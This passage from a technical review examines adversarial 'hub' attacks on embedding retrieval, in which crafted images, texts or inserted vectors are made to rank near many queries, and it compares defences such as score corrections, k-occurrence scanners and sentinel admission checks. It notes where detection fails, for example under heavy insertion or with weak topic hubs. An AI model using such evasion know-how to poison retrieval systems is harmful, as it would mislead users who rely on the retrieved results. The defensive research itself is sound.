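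Zhang and colleagues tested it on their altered images, using the ImageBind encoder and the MS COCO captions. Some images targeted all captions, some targeted captions containing a particular word, and others targeted one of 1,000 clusters of captions. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for each kind of image on the captions it targeted.

| Target of the altered image | First place, uncorrected | First place, QB-Norm | Top 10, uncorrected | Top 10, QB-Norm |
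|---|---|---|---|---|
| All captions | 85.1 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 12.2 |
| Captions with one word | 28.6 | 22.9 | 61.7 | 53.6 |
| One cluster of captions | 100.0 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

The correction worked well against a general hub, raising the share of captions whose correct image ranked first from 10.9% to 49.7%. With no attack, it raised this share slightly, from 48.4% to 49.9%. A variant that is more than 100 times faster gave less protection, and the general hub still reached the top 10 for 45.2% of captions.

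The topic hubs mostly survived. Zhang and colleagues explain that their target queries differ from the typical queries in the bank. A calculation with CSLS shows how this can happen. Suppose the bank has one query on each of 1,000 topics and K is 10. A topic hub has a cosine of 0.60 with every query on its topic, and a general hub has 0.55 with every query. The correct passage has 0.50 with the user's query and 0.30 with other queries on the topic. The topic hub and the correct passage each have 0.10 with every query on other topics.

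| Passage | Cosine with the user's query | Corrected score, one bank query on the topic | Corrected score, ten bank queries on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic hub | **0.60** | **1.05** | 0.60 |
| General hub | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Correct passage | 0.50 | 0.88 | **0.70** |

When the bank has only one query on the topic, nine of the ten cosines in the topic hub's average come from unrelated queries, so its penalty is only 0.15, compared with 0.55 for the general hub. With ten bank queries on the topic, the topic hub's penalty rises to 0.60 and the correct passage ranks first. A bank would therefore need several queries on every topic an attacker might choose. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a representative bank could require millions or billions of queries.

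The correction did remove the topic hubs from most unrelated results. Across all captions, the rate at which the cluster images ranked first fell from 8.6% to 0.1%. The rates on targeted captions may be too high, however, because the test captions probably include those used to create the images, as in the earlier cluster test. These attacks also weren't designed to get around the correction, so QB-Norm's success against general hubs doesn't guarantee that it would stop an attacker who prepares for it.

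### Corrections against inserted vectors

Li and colleagues tested four other corrections against their vector attack on Contriever:

- CL2 subtracts the mean from the embeddings and scales them to length 1.
- ZN gives every coordinate a mean of zero and a variance of 1.
- TCPR finds the centroid of a query's nearest neighbours and removes that direction from the query.
- noHub computes new embeddings that balance an even spread over the sphere against keeping similar items together.

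The table shows the percentage of top-10 places that the inserted vectors took. The figure in brackets is the percentage of the original top-10 results that the correction kept when there was no attack.

| Correction | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 (100) | 80.5 (100) | 83.2 (100) |
| CL2 | 1.7 (59) | 12.3 (77) | 10.0 (67) |
| ZN | 83.1 (86) | 65.4 (90) | 68.7 (87) |
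| TCPR | 0.1 (1) | 0.1 (2) | 0.1 (1) |
| noHub | 0.7 (5) | 13.9 (11) | 47.3 (10) |

TCPR stopped the attack almost completely, but it also lost nearly all the original results. It removes the direction shared by a query's nearest neighbours, which contains much of the query's meaning. This moves the query away from both the inserted vectors and the relevant passages, so the low attack figure has little value.

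CL2 and ZN both subtract the mean, but only CL2 gave much protection, probably because of the similarity measure. Subtracting the same vector from every embedding doesn't change the Euclidean distances between them. If the search after ZN ranked by Euclidean distance, only ZN's rescaling of each coordinate could affect the ranking, which would explain why most of the original results remained and the attack still worked. CL2 scales the vectors to length 1 after centring, so subtracting the mean does affect the ranking.

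Li and colleagues consider CL2 the best compromise. The figures in brackets measure how much the results changed, and may overstate the loss of accuracy because some of the original results could have been natural hubs that did not answer the query. Measuring the actual loss would require judgements of which passages are relevant, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, where the correct image for each caption was known.

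### Detection by counting

A system can detect and remove items with a suspiciously high k-occurrence instead of changing every score. Li and colleagues' version uses about 1% of the stored vectors from each cluster as test queries. It counts how often each stored vector appears among the queries' nearest neighbours and removes any vector whose count is more than twice the median of the nonzero counts.

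This reduced the share of places taken by inserted vectors from 93.7% to 1.1% on HotpotQA and from 80.5% to 1.1% on MS MARCO. On collections without an attack, it removed only about 0.1% of the vectors and kept more than 99% of the original top-10 results. It changes far fewer results than CL2 but requires an extra search over the collection.

On Natural Questions, the inserted vectors still took 31.8% of the places. Li and colleagues suggest that this collection has more natural hubs, which makes inserted hubs harder to distinguish from natural ones. Another possible cause is that the system calculates the median after the attack. If inserted vectors make up more than half of the vectors with a count above zero, the median is one of their counts, and few of them will have counts more than twice the median.

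*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate scanner, which is open source. Four of the five authors work at Cisco, a network equipment and security company, and the fifth is at Tel Aviv University. In Cisco's announcement, Chang, Habler and Narajala describe the research as the technical foundation for part of Cisco's AI Defense product.

It works in four main steps:

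1. It samples queries. In the tests there were 10,000, half of them random stored items and half cluster centroids.
2. It retrieves the 20 nearest items for each query and counts how often each item appears, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches.
3. It converts each item's total into a robust z-score, which measures how far the item is above the median.
4. It combines this score with other signs of a hub, including how widely the item's appearances spread over clusters of queries.

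An ordinary z-score divides an item's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, and a strong hub inflates both the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose seven items have counts of 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 60. The mean is 12.4 and the standard deviation is 19.4, so the hub's z-score is only 2.4. The robust version uses the median and the median absolute deviation instead. The median is 5, and the median distance from it is 1. With the usual scaling factor of 1.4826, the hub scores (60 − 5)/1.4826, or about 37.

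The spread measure is the entropy of an item's appearances over the query clusters, scaled from 0 for a single cluster to 1 for an even spread over all of them. General hubs scored 0.92 and topic hubs 0.06. A genuine item usually appears for queries on its own subject, so a high score is suspicious, but the measure does not help detect topic hubs.

### How well did the Cisco scanner work?

Habler and colleagues planted ten general hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 images. When the scanner flagged 0.2% of the items, or ten, for staff to examine, it found nine of the ten hubs in each collection, a recall of 90%. When it flagged 0.4%, or 20 items, it found all ten, so half of the alerts were false.

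In a collection of financial texts, the scanner found all five planted hubs with five alerts. Habler and colleagues optimised all these hubs as vectors directly in the embedding space, so none came from a real image or text. With so few hubs, a single miss lowers recall by 10 or 20 percentage points.

The scanner's developers also ran these tests themselves, but there is some independent confirmation. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) ran the scanner on their own collection of 100,000 documents, and it found every hub they had planted as a vector.

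To estimate the number of false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned a million MS MARCO passages without planting any hubs. No passage scored above 10, while the hubs in their small collections had scored 13 to 17, and they recommend investigating any score above 10. But scores from the two settings may not be comparable, because with 10,000 sample queries the average item appears about 40 times in a collection of 5,000 and 0.2 times in a collection of a million. Planting hubs among the million passages would have been a better test.

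Scanning also becomes less reliable when an attacker inserts many items, because they change what counts as normal. The robust z-score separated hubs from other items perfectly when hubs made up at most 2% of the collection. At 30%, in a collection of computer code, a random hub outscored a random normal item only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Checking documents before admission

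A periodic scan leaves a new hub active until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma therefore check each document before it becomes searchable. They keep a set of M sample queries, called sentinels, together with the retrieval threshold of each. The score of a new document d is

h(d) = (number of sentinels whose similarity to d exceeds their retrieval threshold) ÷ M.

h(d) is the success rate that document d would have on the sentinels if the system admitted it. If h(d) is above a chosen limit, the system quarantines the document for review.

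Pathak and Sharma tested the check with the encoder BGE-large on 100,000 documents, mainly about finance and medicine, using k = 10. Their 5,571 sentinels were 500 cluster centroids and half of the available queries, and the simulated attacker used the other half. They set the limit so that about 1% of ordinary documents would exceed it. This limit was 0.0007 of the sentinels, or about four. By the formula for the average k-occurrence, a document reaches the top 10 for an average of 0.56 sentinels.

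| Kind of document | Share quarantined |
|---|---|
| General hubs, inserted as vectors | 100% |
| Topic hubs, inserted as vectors | 100% |
| Topic hubs, inserted as text (average of five runs) | 91% |
| Natural hubs (the most retrieved 1% of documents) | 86% |
| Random documents | 1.2% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1.1% |

Recall for the text attacks was 0.91 ± 0.07, with a low of 0.79 in one run. The attack texts were not fluent, and their vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with the ideal vectors.

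Flagging 86% of natural hubs is a serious practical problem, because these are the documents people retrieve most, and some may be useful answers to many questions. If about 1.2% of all genuine documents are quarantined, roughly 70% of those are natural hubs. On a second collection, of general web and encyclopedia texts, the check flagged 94% of natural hubs. Pathak and Sharma propose using a document's source to decide these cases, but they did not test the two checks together.

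They also argue that the score alone cannot separate natural from adversarial hubs, but judging by their figures, this seems to depend on how strong the attack is. The median natural hub exceeded the thresholds of 0.11% of sentinels, and 99% of natural hubs were at or below 0.29%. The topic hubs in the main test averaged 6.6%. A limit of 0.3% would therefore admit nearly all natural hubs and still be far below the average topic hub. It would also miss more of the weaker attacks, some of which already go undetected at the lower limit.

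### The cost of the check

The check is fast because it compares a document only with the sentinels. Scoring took 0.18 milliseconds per document. Updating the retrieval thresholds took another 0.72 milliseconds, since each admitted document can raise some of them. Together, these steps took 3.1% of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to add a document, most of which was spent computing its embedding.

The system stores each sentinel's 50 highest similarities, so it can find the new threshold after most deletions without searching the collection again. In tests with up to 80,000 documents, the updated thresholds were identical to those from a full recalculation, and the time per document did not grow with the size of the collection.

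Accuracy depends on how well the sentinels represent real queries. The rank correlation between h(d) and a document's k-occurrence over all available queries was 0.77 with the sentinels used in the tests and 0.92 with 8,000 sentinels. The limit applies to each document separately, so many weak hubs could together have a large effect. Pathak and Sharma suggest monitoring for new documents that cluster in one region, but did not test such attacks.

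### Does scanning by topic help?

The two research groups disagree about whether systems should also count retrievals separately for each topic. Habler and colleagues planted ten topic hubs in a collection that also contained 15 harmless general hubs. When limited to ten alerts, the scan over all queries flagged only general hubs. When they restricted the scan to queries on the targeted topic, it found all ten topic hubs.

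Pathak and Sharma compared their overall score with a topic score, which is based on the topic in which a document is most unusual. For topic hubs inserted as vectors, the topic score found no additional hubs with any of five encoders. Over five runs with BGE-large, it raised recall by an average of 0.018, and the confidence interval included zero. For text attacks, its average recall was 0.85, compared with 0.91 for the overall score.

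Much of the disagreement comes from how each system raises an alert. The Cisco test allowed a fixed number of alerts, so 15 stronger hubs could use them up before ten weaker ones were flagged. The admission check has a fixed limit, which any number of documents can exceed. Even in the Cisco test, the overall score ranked a random topic hub above a random normal item 99.5% of the time. In a collection of about 5,000, only about 25 normal items, including the 15 harmless hubs, therefore ranked above the average topic hub.

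The restricted scan also had an advantage because the topic to examine was known in advance. One of the collections that Habler and colleagues used has 101 categories of food. Ten alerts for each category would mean examining up to 1,010 of its 5,010 images. If the overall scan had flagged that many images, they would probably have included the topic hubs too.

Pathak and Sharma offer a geometric reason why the overall score is enough. If all queries share a large mean offset, the centroid of each topic points in nearly the same direction as the centroid of all queries. An item aimed at one topic is then also close to queries on other topics, so it shows up in the overall count.

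They measured this with the average cosine between the topic centroids and the overall centroid. If topics are equally common and their centroids have the same length, this average equals the length of the overall centroid divided by the length of a topic centroid. The average was 0.47 for MiniLM, 0.86 for BGE-large and 0.96 for E5-large.

In their results, the overall score found only 58% of topic hubs on E5-large but all of them on MiniLM, although this explanation predicts that they should be easiest to detect on E5-large, where the topics are most closely aligned. A large offset raises an item's similarity to queries on other topics, but it also raises those queries' retrieval thresholds.

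The low limit may explain the result better. In the main test, topics with at least one query had about 16 sentinels on average, and the limit was about four. A topic hub that exceeded the thresholds of a third of its own topic's sentinels would therefore be over the limit even if it never appeared for another topic. This would happen with any encoder, with or without an offset.

It also fits the exception Pathak and Sharma found in a collection of COVID-19 research with only 50 queries, where both scores missed some effective topic hubs. The topic-specific score did worse than the overall one because the genuine documents on that topic were also close together and often appeared in each other's results. Adding sentinels on such a topic might help more than scoring it separately.

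### Filters and training for more even embeddings

Simpler filters reject texts with unusually long vectors or improbable wording. Attacks designed to avoid these features make the filters less effective, although the attack on Contriever-MS lost much of its success without long vectors. For images, Zhang and colleagues tested transformations such as compression and blurring as defenses, which reduced ordinary first-place accuracy by an average of 14.1%. An image altered to withstand these transformations still ranked first for 24.6% of captions on ImageBind.

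Training an encoder to produce more even embeddings would change the geometry itself, but there is only indirect evidence for it as a defence. The fine-tuning experiment with Qwen3-0.6B reduced the mean cosine between documents but included no poisoning attack on the fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues tested an attack on centred embeddings, but they centred them after training.

Habler and colleagues note that NeighborRetr, a method that balances the influence of hubs during training, addresses natural hubs, not inserted ones.

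Another option is adversarial training, which trains an encoder on examples of attacks. Zhang and colleagues doubt that it would scale to modern retrieval models. They also point to a conflict between its aims, because an encoder must respond to small differences to tell genuine items apart, but an attacker can exploit that sensitivity.

Removing the overall offset would probably not protect individual topics, since single-topic attacks still had some success on MiniLM, which has almost no offset.
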